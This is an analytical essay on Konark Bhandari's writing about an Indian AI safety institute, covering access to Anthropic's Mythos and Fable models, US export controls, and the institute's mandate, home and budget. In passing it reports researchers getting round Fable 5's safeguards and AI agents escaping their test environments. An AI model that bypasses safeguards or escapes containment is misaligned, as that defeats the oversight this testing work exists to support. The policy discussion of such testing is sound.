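# Konark Bhandari and the case for an Indian AI safety institute

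## What Konark Bhandari has written about AI safety institutes

Konark Bhandari is a lawyer and a fellow at Carnegie India, the Indian centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. He writes mainly about semiconductors, export controls and space. In *Build, Not Buy*, published in the summer of 2026, Bhandari (2026) argued that India might have earned early access to some of the most capable AI models if it had first built certain things, including "safety institutes". Carnegie India had by then been considering for two years whether India needs such an institute and what it should look like, but Bhandari's colleagues wrote most of what the centre published on the question.

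Bhandari came to the subject through competition law. According to his Carnegie Endowment staff biography, *Konark Bhandari*, he worked at the Competition Commission of India, the country's antitrust regulator, where he briefed the chairperson on live cases and wrote speeches. He also spent several years at the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia in Singapore. His Council on Foreign Relations biography, also titled *Konark Bhandari*, lists export controls and technology transfer among his subjects. He was one of five contributors to *How Washington and New Delhi Can Further Tech Ties* by Chaudhuri, Priyadarshini and colleagues (2022), a collection on civilian space, quantum technology and chip supply chains. He comes to AI from trade and industrial policy, and model testing has never been his main work.

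### The institutes and the Indian programme

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. It mainly studies frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Much of the interest in these institutes concerns pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before the developer releases it. An institute without legal powers can do this only if developers give it access, so its standing with a handful of companies matters a lot.

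The idea spread through a series of international summits, as Tejas Bharadwaj, a researcher at Carnegie India, recounts in his chapter of *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). At Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including India, signed a declaration on the risks and opportunities of frontier AI. Governments and companies at the summit also agreed that states should test next-generation models before deployment, in part through state-backed institutes. The United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore and the EU set up such bodies, and this trend came to be called the "Bletchley effect".

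At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders of a small group of mostly rich countries issued the Seoul Declaration, which called for new or larger safety institutes and an international network to connect them. India did not endorse it, and Bharadwaj counts India among the notable absentees. Ministers from a wider group issued a separate statement recognising the institutes' "unique role" in international cooperation, which India signed alongside the EU and 26 other countries.

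The term "safety institute" was slightly dated by the time Bhandari used it in July 2026, and he called the British institute by its old name. It had become the UK AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Bharadwaj describes the institutes' newer work as testing for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, setting standards and making voluntary agreements with companies. He also counted fifteen references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley summit's declaration, fourteen in Seoul's, six in Paris's in 2025 and none in New Delhi's in February 2026, which used the phrase "secure and trusted AI". Even so, a working group at the New Delhi summit proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared repository for testing and evaluating AI systems in developing countries.

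India's own plans are part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, which the Union Cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, roughly $1.2 billion (a crore is ten million). As Bhandari notes, around ₹4,568 crore of this was for computing capacity. Ajay Kumar, a former defence secretary, describes the mission's seven pillars in *A Tech Policy Planning Guide for India*, a policy collection by Bhandari, Kumar and colleagues (2024). The pillars are computing, Indian-built models, a data platform, funding for applications, skills, finance for startups, and safe and ethical AI, which the government calls Safe and Trusted AI. By October 2024 outside observers already expected an institute to come out of this last pillar, as Sahiba (2024) wrote in *India's AI Safety Institute*, an article for the website Tech Policy Press.

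### Who wrote what, 2024 to 2026

On 28 June 2024, five weeks after the Seoul summit, Amlan Mohanty and Bharadwaj published *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), an essay that compared national approaches and examined the need for an institute in India. In September Rudra Chaudhuri, then director of Carnegie India, followed with *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (2024), which he presented as "a set of loose thoughts" on what an Indian institute might look like. Bhandari did not co-write either piece. His own commentary that September was *U.S.-India Tech Partnership Through the Lens of U.S. Export Controls* (2024).

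The first paper under Bhandari's name to discuss AI safety institutes is *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)* (Chaudhuri and Bhandari, 2024), a long paper dated 23 October 2024. The iCET was a framework for technology cooperation run by the two countries' national security councils, and the paper assesses what it had delivered in space, defence, semiconductors, export controls, biotechnology and AI. Three paragraphs in the middle of the section on AI and biotechnology discuss safety institutes.

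In those paragraphs Chaudhuri and Bhandari call the creation of national institutes "strategically important" and find it noteworthy that India signed the Seoul ministerial statement. They quote Mohanty and Bharadwaj, who had urged the government to convene a dialogue on the need for an Indian institute. They then predict that India will announce its own version, "perhaps by the end of 2024". India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute about a month later than that, on 30 January 2025.

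Bhandari and his co-author recommend a "Track 1.5-like" dialogue, in which officials meet experts from outside government, so that Indians can discuss "structures, imperatives, and institutional designs" with people who have set up institutes or are doing so. They also want the participants to develop similar ways of assessing categories of risk and setting thresholds. Such discussions had begun that same month at a workshop in Bengaluru, where Indian officials and companies met representatives of the British, American and Singaporean institutes. The two had also met EU officials in Brussels to hear how their talks with the US institute were going, and they thought it crucial for India to stay in touch with that institute.

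Following their colleagues Mohanty and Bharadwaj, Chaudhuri and Bhandari list four ways to build an institute: inside a national standards body, as in the United States; at a university, as in Singapore; within a regulatory authority, as in the EU; or without enforcement authority, as in the United Kingdom. The list mixes where an institute sits with what powers it holds, and the British entry covers only its powers. They express no preference among the four. They write that a new Indian body should be open to collaboration and follow "national imperatives", a condition that almost any design could meet.

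Bhandari and Chaudhuri signed the whole paper jointly, without saying who wrote which part. Chaudhuri had published his own essay on the subject a month earlier, so the passage may owe more to him, but that is only a guess. It is safest to say that Bhandari co-signed a call for a dialogue about institutional design and a forecast that India would set up an institute.

The policy collection with Bhandari as its first-named author appeared three weeks later, on 13 November 2024. He signed the introduction but wrote only two of the nine separately signed chapters, one on semiconductors and one on a draft Digital Competition Bill. His colleagues wrote the rest. Neither the introduction nor any of the chapters mentions an AI safety institute.

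The introduction does advise finding out whether AI raises novel or unique risks, and assessing the likelihood of market failure, before bringing in regulation. Bhandari is summarising the chapter "AI in India: Regulate or Wait?", by Mohanty and Shatakratu Sahu. They start from the interim report of an expert panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which sorted AI risks into malicious use, unintended consequences and structural risks, and conceded that nobody can foresee every risk. Mohanty and Sahu therefore ask only whether AI poses new risks that one can reasonably anticipate and that existing law cannot handle. They recommend an evidence-based assessment of risks in Indian conditions, a review of current statutes and studies of the market. For deepfakes, they think an amendment or a fresh reading of existing law might be enough. They consider new regulation premature until that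 work is done.

Nothing in this counts against a safety institute. An institute that tests models but has no regulatory powers would be one obvious way to gather the evidence Mohanty and Sahu ask for. They do not suggest it, which is a little surprising since Mohanty co-wrote the June essay. Not all the contributors agree that India should wait. In his chapter, Kumar favours binding rules for AI and proposes that a committee under a retired Supreme Court judge draft them. Bhandari's introduction repeats the cautious advice but omits Kumar's proposal.

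Bhandari's chapter on the competition bill shows a similar caution in his own field. The bill would have placed special duties on large digital companies before any wrongdoing. He objected that the regulator was hardly using the powers it had, counting six interim-order cases in five years, and asked whether it could do more with them before Parliament added a new regime. I would not infer from this that he would be sceptical of a new AI body too, since a law that restricts companies and an institute that tests their models raise different worries, and Bhandari does not connect them.

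Safety institutes came up less often in Bhandari's work after the government's announcement of January 2025 than one might have expected. In May 2025 he co-wrote an article with three others on technology cooperation with Britain, which had set up the first safety institute. *The India-United Kingdom Technology and Security Initiative* (Chaudhuri, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2025) proposed joint work on quantum computing, chips and gene editing, and closer ties between the initiative and the IndiaAI Mission. It does not mention either country's institute, although cooperation on testing would have fitted the article well and Chaudhuri and Bharadwaj had written about Indian safety institutes the year before.

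The April 2026 collection on the Delhi summit (Singh and colleagues) has the same division of labour. Bharadwaj wrote the chapter on AI safety. He ends it by suggesting that Switzerland, the next host, open a discussion about an international body, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to audit AI models for countries and startups that cannot afford to do so themselves. Bhandari wrote the chapter on computing power, where he looks for positions in the hardware supply chain that would give India bargaining strength and does not mention safety institutes.

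The remaining paper, *Build, Not Buy*, published on 31 July 2026, is also mostly about chips. In a single sentence, Bhandari lists "the safety institutes, the evaluation and testing frameworks" and business-grade security infrastructure as things India has not yet built. Later, he briefly mentions the infrastructure "to evaluate frontier AI safely" as one of the things India knows it lacks. He does not say whether the plural "institutes" means several Indian bodies or the general type, and he does not discuss the institute that MeitY had announced eighteen months earlier.

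Bhandari does not propose a mandate, institutional home, budget or staff for an Indian institute in any of these texts. Mohanty and Bharadwaj, and separately Chaudhuri, wrote the Carnegie India essays on design. Bhandari could conceivably have gone further in panel remarks than in his published work, for example at a panel on US-India technology cooperation held by Hudson, a Washington think tank.

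In 2026 Bhandari added a reason for wanting an institute. The October 2024 paper discusses export controls on AI models immediately after safety institutes. In it, Chaudhuri and Bhandari report that the US Commerce Department was considering limits on the export of closed models, targeting China and Russia, and that Indian insiders were asking, "Could this happen to us?" But they treat institutes as a matter for international cooperation and export controls as a separate problem to raise with Washington. In July 2026 Bhandari connected the two, suggesting that a domestic capacity to test AI might have helped India get access to the models.

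## Bhandari's argument that safety institutes could earn India access to frontier models

Bhandari's argument for safety institutes starts with supply chains. In *Build, Not Buy*, he argues that India's AI strategy assumes the country can keep buying computing power abroad, running models that foreign companies trained and adding Indian applications on top. The government has described its approach as "AI diffusion", meaning that it wants to spread applications across sectors. If a foreign government or supplier withdrew the chips or the models, the applications would stop working. Bhandari thinks two recent events show that this could happen.

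One was the Framework for AI Diffusion, a US rule issued by the Biden administration in January 2025 that limited how many AI chips buyers in most countries could import. It exempted eighteen countries, which Bhandari describes as semiconductor hubs, close NATO allies or members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing network of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Buyers elsewhere could get higher limits only if their government gave Washington assurances, and he doubts that India had the diplomatic and regulatory capacity for this. Washington has since rescinded the framework. He adds that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recently found that the rescission is itself a rule and must go to Congress before it can formally take effect. This finding is procedural and is not evidence that anyone in Washington wants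 to restore the limits.

The other event came in April 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and let only selected organisations use it. Bhandari counts roughly forty, made up of thirty-nine American organisations and the UK institute. He also cites a later US order that made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to another model, Fable 5. He writes that these restrictions were a warning to people who thought India's large market would win it preferential access. India had not built the institutes, testing frameworks and secure infrastructure that "might have earned early access".

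He does not explain how a safety institute would earn this access. Presumably a company that fears misuse of its model would be more willing to share it with a body that can test it competently, keep it secure and report useful findings back. That is plausible, but the British institute is his only example.

### Who had access, and when

Bhandari's count of forty is roughly right, though a little low. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the company's scheme for sharing Mythos Preview, names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and mentions "over 40 additional organizations" that build or maintain critical software. Bhandari's figure may cover only this second group. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the total as "roughly 50 initial partners".

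The announcements give no breakdown by nationality, so they cannot confirm the figure of thirty-nine. Other Indian analysts describe the group slightly differently. *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, a policy brief from the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank, calls the consortium "entirely American". Meghna Pradhan (2026), in *The Making of a Mythos*, calls it largely American "barring a few exceptions". Bhandari's former colleague Rudra Chaudhuri (2026), in *Securing Access to Frontier AI*, agrees with him that the UK institute was the only recipient from outside the United States. Nobody puts an Indian organisation in the first group, which matters most for Bhandari's argument.

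However, Bhandari's list combines two kinds of access. The Glasswing partners used Mythos to scan their own software for flaws. The UK institute tested the model itself, and found that it solved 73 per cent of a set of expert-level hacking challenges that no model could complete before April 2025. India mainly wanted the kind of access the partners had. Its finance minister had called the model an unprecedented challenge and told banks to secure their systems, and the government sought access for CERT-In, the national agency that responds to cyber incidents. A safety institute would more naturally have received the model for testing, which helps a government understand a threat but does not by itself fix flaws in banks' software.

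Some Indian organisations soon gained access, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries on 2 June. Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the news agency PTI, put the number of Indian recipients in single digits and said they included public bodies and private firms. Myind's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026) said they came from cybersecurity, telecoms, banking and finance, and did not include the big Indian IT services companies. Bhandari's article appeared eight weeks later and does not mention any of this.

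His account of the Fable 5 order is accurate but incomplete. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the general public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, for a small number of trusted partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a first-hand account. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter ordering the suspension.

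Bhandari does not mention that the controls led to American users losing access too, or how soon they ended. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's own tests, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), showed that several weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. The company trained a new filter to block the technique, and Washington lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, a month before *Build, Not Buy* came out.

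The episode supports Bhandari's worry that American controls are unpredictable, but it gives little support to his argument about institutes. The UK institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet British users lost the model along with everyone else. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic offered Mythos to the European Union in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the order ended the offer within days.

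Since then, the Fable models have been fairly easy to access, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Access to Mythos took longer because Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, after the US government approved this on 26 June, and kept negotiating with Washington over its other partners. In mid-July, India's IT secretary said that talks with Anthropic and the US authorities were still under way, according to the news agency IANS in *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). In the meantime, CERT-In was using other models, which offered around 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities.

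By early November CERT-In had Mythos too. Ministry sources quoted in Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* said the agency would use the model slowly, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem." Anthropic had also opened an application scheme in October, with three levels of access for qualifying security teams. So after months of talks India got much of what Bhandari said it lacked, but the access went to a cybersecurity agency and to companies rather than to a safety institute.

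### Why Britain was the exception

Japan and Singapore both had safety institutes in April 2026, and the EU had its AI Office. By Bhandari's count, none of them received Mythos Preview, so having an institute was not enough to get access. It was also not the usual route, since nearly all the recipients were American organisations, many of them companies with a lot of important software to protect. The one foreign recipient was Britain's safety institute, which gives his argument some support. But that is a single case, and Britain differs from India in several other ways that could explain it.

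One is the institute's record of testing frontier models, which goes back to November 2023, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, by October 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting voluntary work with it and its American counterpart, CAISI, and developers were giving the two bodies deep access to their systems. Anthropic already knew the people who would test Mythos when the model arrived. An Indian institute founded in 2025 would have been a newcomer, even if it was well designed.

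Britain is also a very close American ally. In *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Granados Hernández traces the institute's partnership with the US government to Britain's place in the Five Eyes. Bhandari's description of the chip framework fits this explanation, because the eighteen exempt countries were mostly allies. Anthropic evidently also had commercial reasons to want British users that had nothing to do with the institute. Nine days after it announced Mythos, the company was planning to offer it to British banks within a week, its regional head said in an interview reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

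In September the exception began to look less secure. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK institute, although comparable American organisations did get it, according to a Financial Times story summarised in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no public reason, and British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist. Britain was still in the Five Eyes, and its institute was still one of the most experienced testers in the world. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the Cabinet Office replied that the institute had done pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before.

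The withholding of one model may be a single decision rather than a policy, but the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex thought it showed that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the rules on access as fragmented and says that AI companies set them ad hoc for different parties. Bhandari's word "earned" suggests that access is more settled than this. A good institute might improve India's chances of being offered access to a model, but it would have to win access again for the next one.

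The last item on his list, secure infrastructure, is probably the best supported. Anthropic required the 150 organisations it added in June to meet its security requirements before they could use Mythos. It also chose organisations whose software mattered to many people, and for most of them it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million. Many Indian banks, telecoms companies and public systems could argue that their software matters to that many people. But they would also need good security of their own, and a national testing institute would help with that only indirectly.

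### Other ways to get access, or to do without it

In May 2026 Chaudhuri, who had by then moved to the Observer Research Foundation, another Indian think tank, proposed a different approach, which he called a "Trusted AI Corridor". It would be a set of protocols between the Indian and US governments that made it legal and easier for American companies to share models with Indian users and officials. He expects those companies and the US government to decide together who gets the most capable models, with export controllers eventually taking charge. Treaty allies such as Japan and South Korea will probably come first, since many of them already have procedures for receiving controlled technology. India is not a treaty ally, and even export waivers for jet engines and drones have taken enormous effort and a push from the White House.

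Chaudhuri and Bhandari disagree about whether India's market gives it leverage. Chaudhuri thinks it does. He points out that Microsoft and Google had invested over $30 billion in India in eight months, and he expects New Delhi to make market access harder and look for alternatives if Indians cannot use the best American models. Bhandari thinks the Mythos episode showed that the market gave India little leverage. The Takshashila brief offers a narrower version of Chaudhuri's argument. India has about 2,100 global capability centres, the offices where multinationals do engineering and back-office work. American companies run many of them, and some of those companies were Glasswing partners. They would suffer if hackers brought down an Indian power grid, so they have an interest in India being able to defend itself. The brief also recommends a small task force on AI and cybersecurity inside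 the existing security bureaucracy, partly to avoid creating "another permanent body".

Events since May have mostly supported Chaudhuri's view of who decides. Anthropic worked with the US government for weeks before the June expansion, and it needed official approval to bring Mythos 5 back. But he leaves governments and companies to work out what the assurances would be, and a corridor would not have helped in June unless it had also bound the US government, whose order made no exception for allies. His idea is compatible with Bhandari's, since an institute that could test a model securely would be one assurance India could offer, though Chaudhuri, who wrote about an Indian institute in 2024, does not suggest it here.

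Pranesh Prakash, a technology lawyer and policy analyst, thinks India should not ask for access at all. In *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype* (2026), published in April, he warned that if India's critical infrastructure came to depend on proprietary American models, American foreign policy could cut off its defences "by a whim", which is more or less what the Fable order did six weeks later. He would rather India used open models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. He cites a security firm, Aisle, that reproduced many of the publicised Mythos findings with smaller open models, and a study in which a coordinated group of open models found ten previously unknown flaws in Google Chrome. He adds that most successful attacks exploit known but unpatched flaws.

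Anthropic came close to agreeing with that last point in June, when it wrote that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. Prakash is less convincing when he dismisses Mythos as hype. Pradhan says Mythos found 271 flaws in Firefox with no guidance after the first instruction, while an earlier Claude model found 22 in a similar study and needed human steering. She also notes that the attempts to reproduce its results with cheaper models did not match its accuracy. A country that relied only on open models would be safe from a foreign cut-off but would probably have weaker tools than its best-equipped attackers. It would still benefit from a testing institute, which could examine open models without anyone's permission.

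### Chip packaging and the two missions

Rakshit Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that after the June order the Indian government began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure. This strategy is much closer to Bhandari's main interest, since most of *Build, Not Buy* is about how India could make something that the AI powers need.

He had set out the idea in April, in his chapter of the collection by Singh and colleagues. He borrowed the phrase "leveraging bottlenecks" from other Carnegie scholars and suggested the packaging and testing of central processing units as one such bottleneck. AI data centres were using these general-purpose chips more heavily. Packaging and testing them is less demanding than making the most advanced AI chips, and India already has plants for it. He also wanted the government to collect detailed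 data on demand for chips, server racks and cooling equipment, as it had for oil and gas during the US-Iran conflict. He warned that India's negotiating terms might worsen as models grew.

The July article moves on to advanced packaging, in which manufacturers stack chips and place memory close to the processor. Bhandari suggests that India make interposers, which connect the chips in a stack, because they need only a fairly old manufacturing process and US export controls mostly don't apply to them. His model is ASML, the Dutch company that was a distant third in chip-printing machines in the 1990s. It worked for years with the lens maker Zeiss, European research partners and Intel, and is now the only company that makes the most advanced machines.

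A safety institute would make India a more trustworthy recipient of frontier models, while control of a bottleneck would make it harder to refuse. Bhandari does not discuss how the two fit together, and his own figures also cast some doubt on the second idea. If thirty-nine of the forty recipients were American and the other was British, then no Dutch, Taiwanese or South Korean organisation received Mythos Preview in April, although the chip industry depends heavily on all three countries. Bargaining power of this kind may still matter in slower negotiations between governments.

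Bhandari also compares two Indian government programmes. He praises the India Semiconductor Mission, which attracts and subsidises chip manufacturing, for putting together "a small team of industry experts" that started work immediately and published hardly any plans, though the chip plants he admires were only "close to" commercial-scale production when he wrote. He is more critical of the IndiaAI Mission. He lists five official papers on AI between January 2025 and March 2026 and observes that most of them treat computing power as something to buy. He credits the mission with assembling around 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, against an initial goal of 10,000, so his complaint is about what it set out to do.

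Bhandari applies this contrast to the IndiaAI Mission as a whole and does not extend it to a safety institute. The small team of industry experts had the job of persuading chip companies to build factories in India. Testing frontier models calls for different people, so his description of that team is not advice on how to staff an institute.

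## Choosing the mandate, home, funding and staff of an Indian institute

The Indian government began considering how to design an AI safety institute soon after Carnegie India published two essays on the idea. Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official in charge of the IndiaAI Mission, chaired a consultation on 7 October 2024. According to OdishaBytes' *Indian Govt Mulls Setting Up An Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the ministry wanted to know how to structure the institute, what mandate to give it and how it could work with its counterparts abroad. It had sent questions beforehand to companies including Meta, Google and OpenAI, and to industry associations, several Indian Institutes of Technology, policy consultancies and civil society groups.

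### Mandate

An institute has to decide which dangers to look for. The British AI Security Institute concentrates on the dangers of frontier models, tells British and allied governments about new risks and researches solutions. Most Indian proposals give more weight to harms that depend on Indian conditions. Sahiba, who works at The Dialogue, a New Delhi think tank that the ministry consulted, wants a safety framework for applications in sectors such as healthcare, finance and logistics. She argues that AI's effects differ between cultures, so an Indian institute should look for harms within India's mix of societies and languages.

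After the ministry's meeting, the Indian law firm Ikigai Law held a roundtable for more than twenty people from industry, government, embassies, universities and civil society. According to the firm's *India's AI Safety Institute* (2025), the participants recommended benchmarks that cover bias, unrepresentative data and the use of several languages. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, a testing specialist at the company AiEnsured, says in Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) that tests should take account of regional accents, gender, caste, religion and economic differences. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, makes a diplomatic argument for this kind of work, warning that if India waits, others will decide what AI safety means for the developing world.

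The practical case for testing models for harms specific to India is strong. A British tester is unlikely to notice that a bank's chatbot misunderstands Bhojpuri speakers, and an Indian institute could look for such problems in models already on sale without asking the developer's permission. Frontier testing is harder to justify as a national task, because a model that can help someone break into a power grid is as dangerous in Delhi as in London, and the British institute already tests for this ability. India would gain from repeating the work if it could not count on hearing the results, which is a real possibility because the British institute shares its findings with "allied governments" and India is not a treaty ally.

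Some work would serve both purposes. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and an Indian institute could check whether those refusals are as reliable in Hindi or Tamil as in English, which few foreign institutes could do as well.

The mandate also covers whether the institute can compel anyone to act. Mohanty and Bharadwaj expected companies to support an institute because national testing capacity "could help counteract burdensome regulation" and make it easier to sell across borders, but they do not explain how. Presumably test results would show where existing law is good enough, and a company that had passed a respected test in one country could cite the result in another.

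Chaudhuri found both industry and officials more suspicious. Some asked him whether the institute would be one more regulatory bureaucracy in an area already crowded with ministries, and whether India was considering it only because the West wanted it to. He proposed leaving rules to the ministries and keeping the new body well away from them. He thought it did not need to be called an institute and imagined something closer to a shared laboratory, where technologists from Kenya and Nauru would work beside Germans and Americans on agriculture, water or health, and adapt open models using data from India and similar countries. He said this would also meet the safety needs set out at Bletchley, but his essay describes the innovation in much more detail than the testing.

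The government seems to have ruled out regulatory powers early. *BSA Provides Guidance on India AI Safety Institute* (Sanzgiri, 2024), a report on the consultation for the news site Medianama, describes the proposed institute as a hub for standards that would not regulate industry. Participants at Ikigai Law's roundtable also reached a consensus against regulatory powers, though the law firm advises technology companies and had chosen the guests. CeRAI, a centre for responsible AI at IIT Madras, wanted the institute to guide industry self-regulation. In December the opposition MP Derek O'Brien asked the government whether it intended the institute to be an adviser and not a regulator. The reply, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), mentions the consultation and describes India's AI rankings and the progress of the IndiaAI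 Mission at length, but does not answer his question.

Sriya Sridhar, a legal academic in Chennai, makes the best case against a purely advisory body in *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World* (2024). She argues that voluntary standards amount to self-regulation, because each company decides whether they suit it. The British and American institutes have no enforcement powers either, but she points out that the US Federal Trade Commission was already acting against harms from AI. India had no regulator doing this, and its new data protection law had weakened the board that might have done so. An advisory institute would therefore be the only body guiding AI companies for some time. She prefers the EU's AI Office, which can demand information from developers, review their models and impose sanctions.

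By September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, Padmanabhuni went further and asked for an independent regulator that could order tests and fixes, investigate incidents and delay a release. In the same Business Standard article, Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, replies that India mostly uses models others have built. He would make rules binding on companies that use AI in hiring, credit, insurance and public services, and keep them voluntary for model makers. He would reconsider if an Indian laboratory trained a frontier model or an AI system caused widespread harm in India. His immediate priority is independent testing.

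Mangalwedhe's division suits India's position fairly well and does not require the institute to have powers. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and sectoral regulators, so the institute could test a lending model and the banking regulator could act on the result. Developers would probably be more willing to share an unreleased model with a body that could not fine them. But Sridhar's objection would still apply if the sectoral regulators ignored the institute's findings.

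### Home

Britain put its institute inside a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. This gives the institute a direct route to ministers and a recognised place in talks with other governments. It began in April 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute that November.

The United States housed its AI safety institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body within the Commerce Department. NIST is an attractive home because it has a tradition of careful measurement and some distance from politics. Sahiba notes that it also brought together a consortium of more than 280 organisations to work on guidelines.

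In 2026 much of that distance disappeared. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a September presidential order telling federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence. CAISI, the former US AI Safety Institute, now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, an Associated Press investigation, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office and that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Critics feared that the White House might alter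 or mute its findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

Putting an Indian institute inside a standards body would therefore not guarantee its independence, though a law might do more to protect it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a US House committee advanced a bill to give the American centre a statutory basis and authorise its funding. An Indian institute that existed only as part of a government programme would have no statutory protection.

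An institute inside MeitY would be India's closest equivalent to the British arrangement. The ministry's IndiaAI Mission operates through a division of Digital India Corporation, a not-for-profit company under the ministry. Such an institute would be quick to set up, but MeitY also funds the development of Indian models, so the ministry would be testing products it had helped to create and wants to succeed. A standards body would have less of a conflict of interest. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, which writes technical standards for India's telecoms department, was already a partner in three of the eight responsible-AI projects that MeitY listed in its answer to O'Brien.

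Universities are the other main option. Singapore designated an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University as its institute, and Chaudhuri suggested a leading Indian technology university or an incubation hub for social projects. Sahiba proposed a hub-and-spoke model, in which a central office sets the agenda and the spokes include startups, large companies, universities, civil society and government bodies. Several people at the Ikigai roundtable liked this idea, partly because regional centres could respond to local problems. Some also discussed a consortium that would pool expertise and resources. MeitY eventually chose a hub-and-spoke model, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser.

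A network makes good use of expertise that India already has, and testing systems in dozens of languages from one office in Delhi would be hard. The British and American bodies have networks too, as the British institute has given out more than £15 million in research grants and NIST has its consortium. But both also have their own testers at the centre. Choosing a hub and spoke model therefore doesn't settle how much the hub can do by itself, which is more important.

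### Funding

None of the Indian proposals of 2024 specified a budget for the institute. Sahiba wanted the institute to be "well-funded". The Ikigai participants expected shortages of data, computing power and skilled people, and recommended inexpensive methods. Chaudhuri mentioned philanthropy, which had paid for similar shared spaces in Indian health and biotechnology.

Britain's budget gives some idea of what a large institute costs. In its research plans, the science department, DSIT (2025), allots the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the following four years, which it says is enough to maintain current operations. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million, equal to half the £240 million planned for those four years. The American centre gets $10 million a year,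 according to the Associated Press, about an eighth of the British budget.

It is useful to set these sums against the IndiaAI Mission's ₹10,372 crore. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. ThePrint's *India's AI Mission is flying blind without technocrats*, an opinion article by the writer Vasu Eda, puts the mission's budget at $1.25 billion, or about ₹83 to the dollar. A pound is then worth about ₹111. Without the extra £120 million, the calculation for the British institute is:

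- £60 million × ₹111 = ₹6,660 million, or ₹666 crore a year
- ₹666 crore × 5 years, the length of the mission = ₹3,330 crore
- ₹3,330 crore ÷ ₹10,372 crore = 32 per cent

| | Per year | Over five years | Share of the mission's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute with the British budget | ₹666 crore | ₹3,330 crore | 32% |
| Institute with the American budget | ₹83 crore | ₹415 crore | 4% |
| Computing capacity in the IndiaAI Mission | ₹914 crore (average) | ₹4,568 crore | 44% |

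An institute on the British scale would cost almost three-quarters as much as all the mission's computing capacity, and it is hard to imagine any Indian government agreeing to that. This estimate uses the exchange rate from about the time the Cabinet approved the mission, and a weaker rupee would make the British model more expensive. At ₹95 to the dollar, it would cost about 37 per cent of the mission's total budget.

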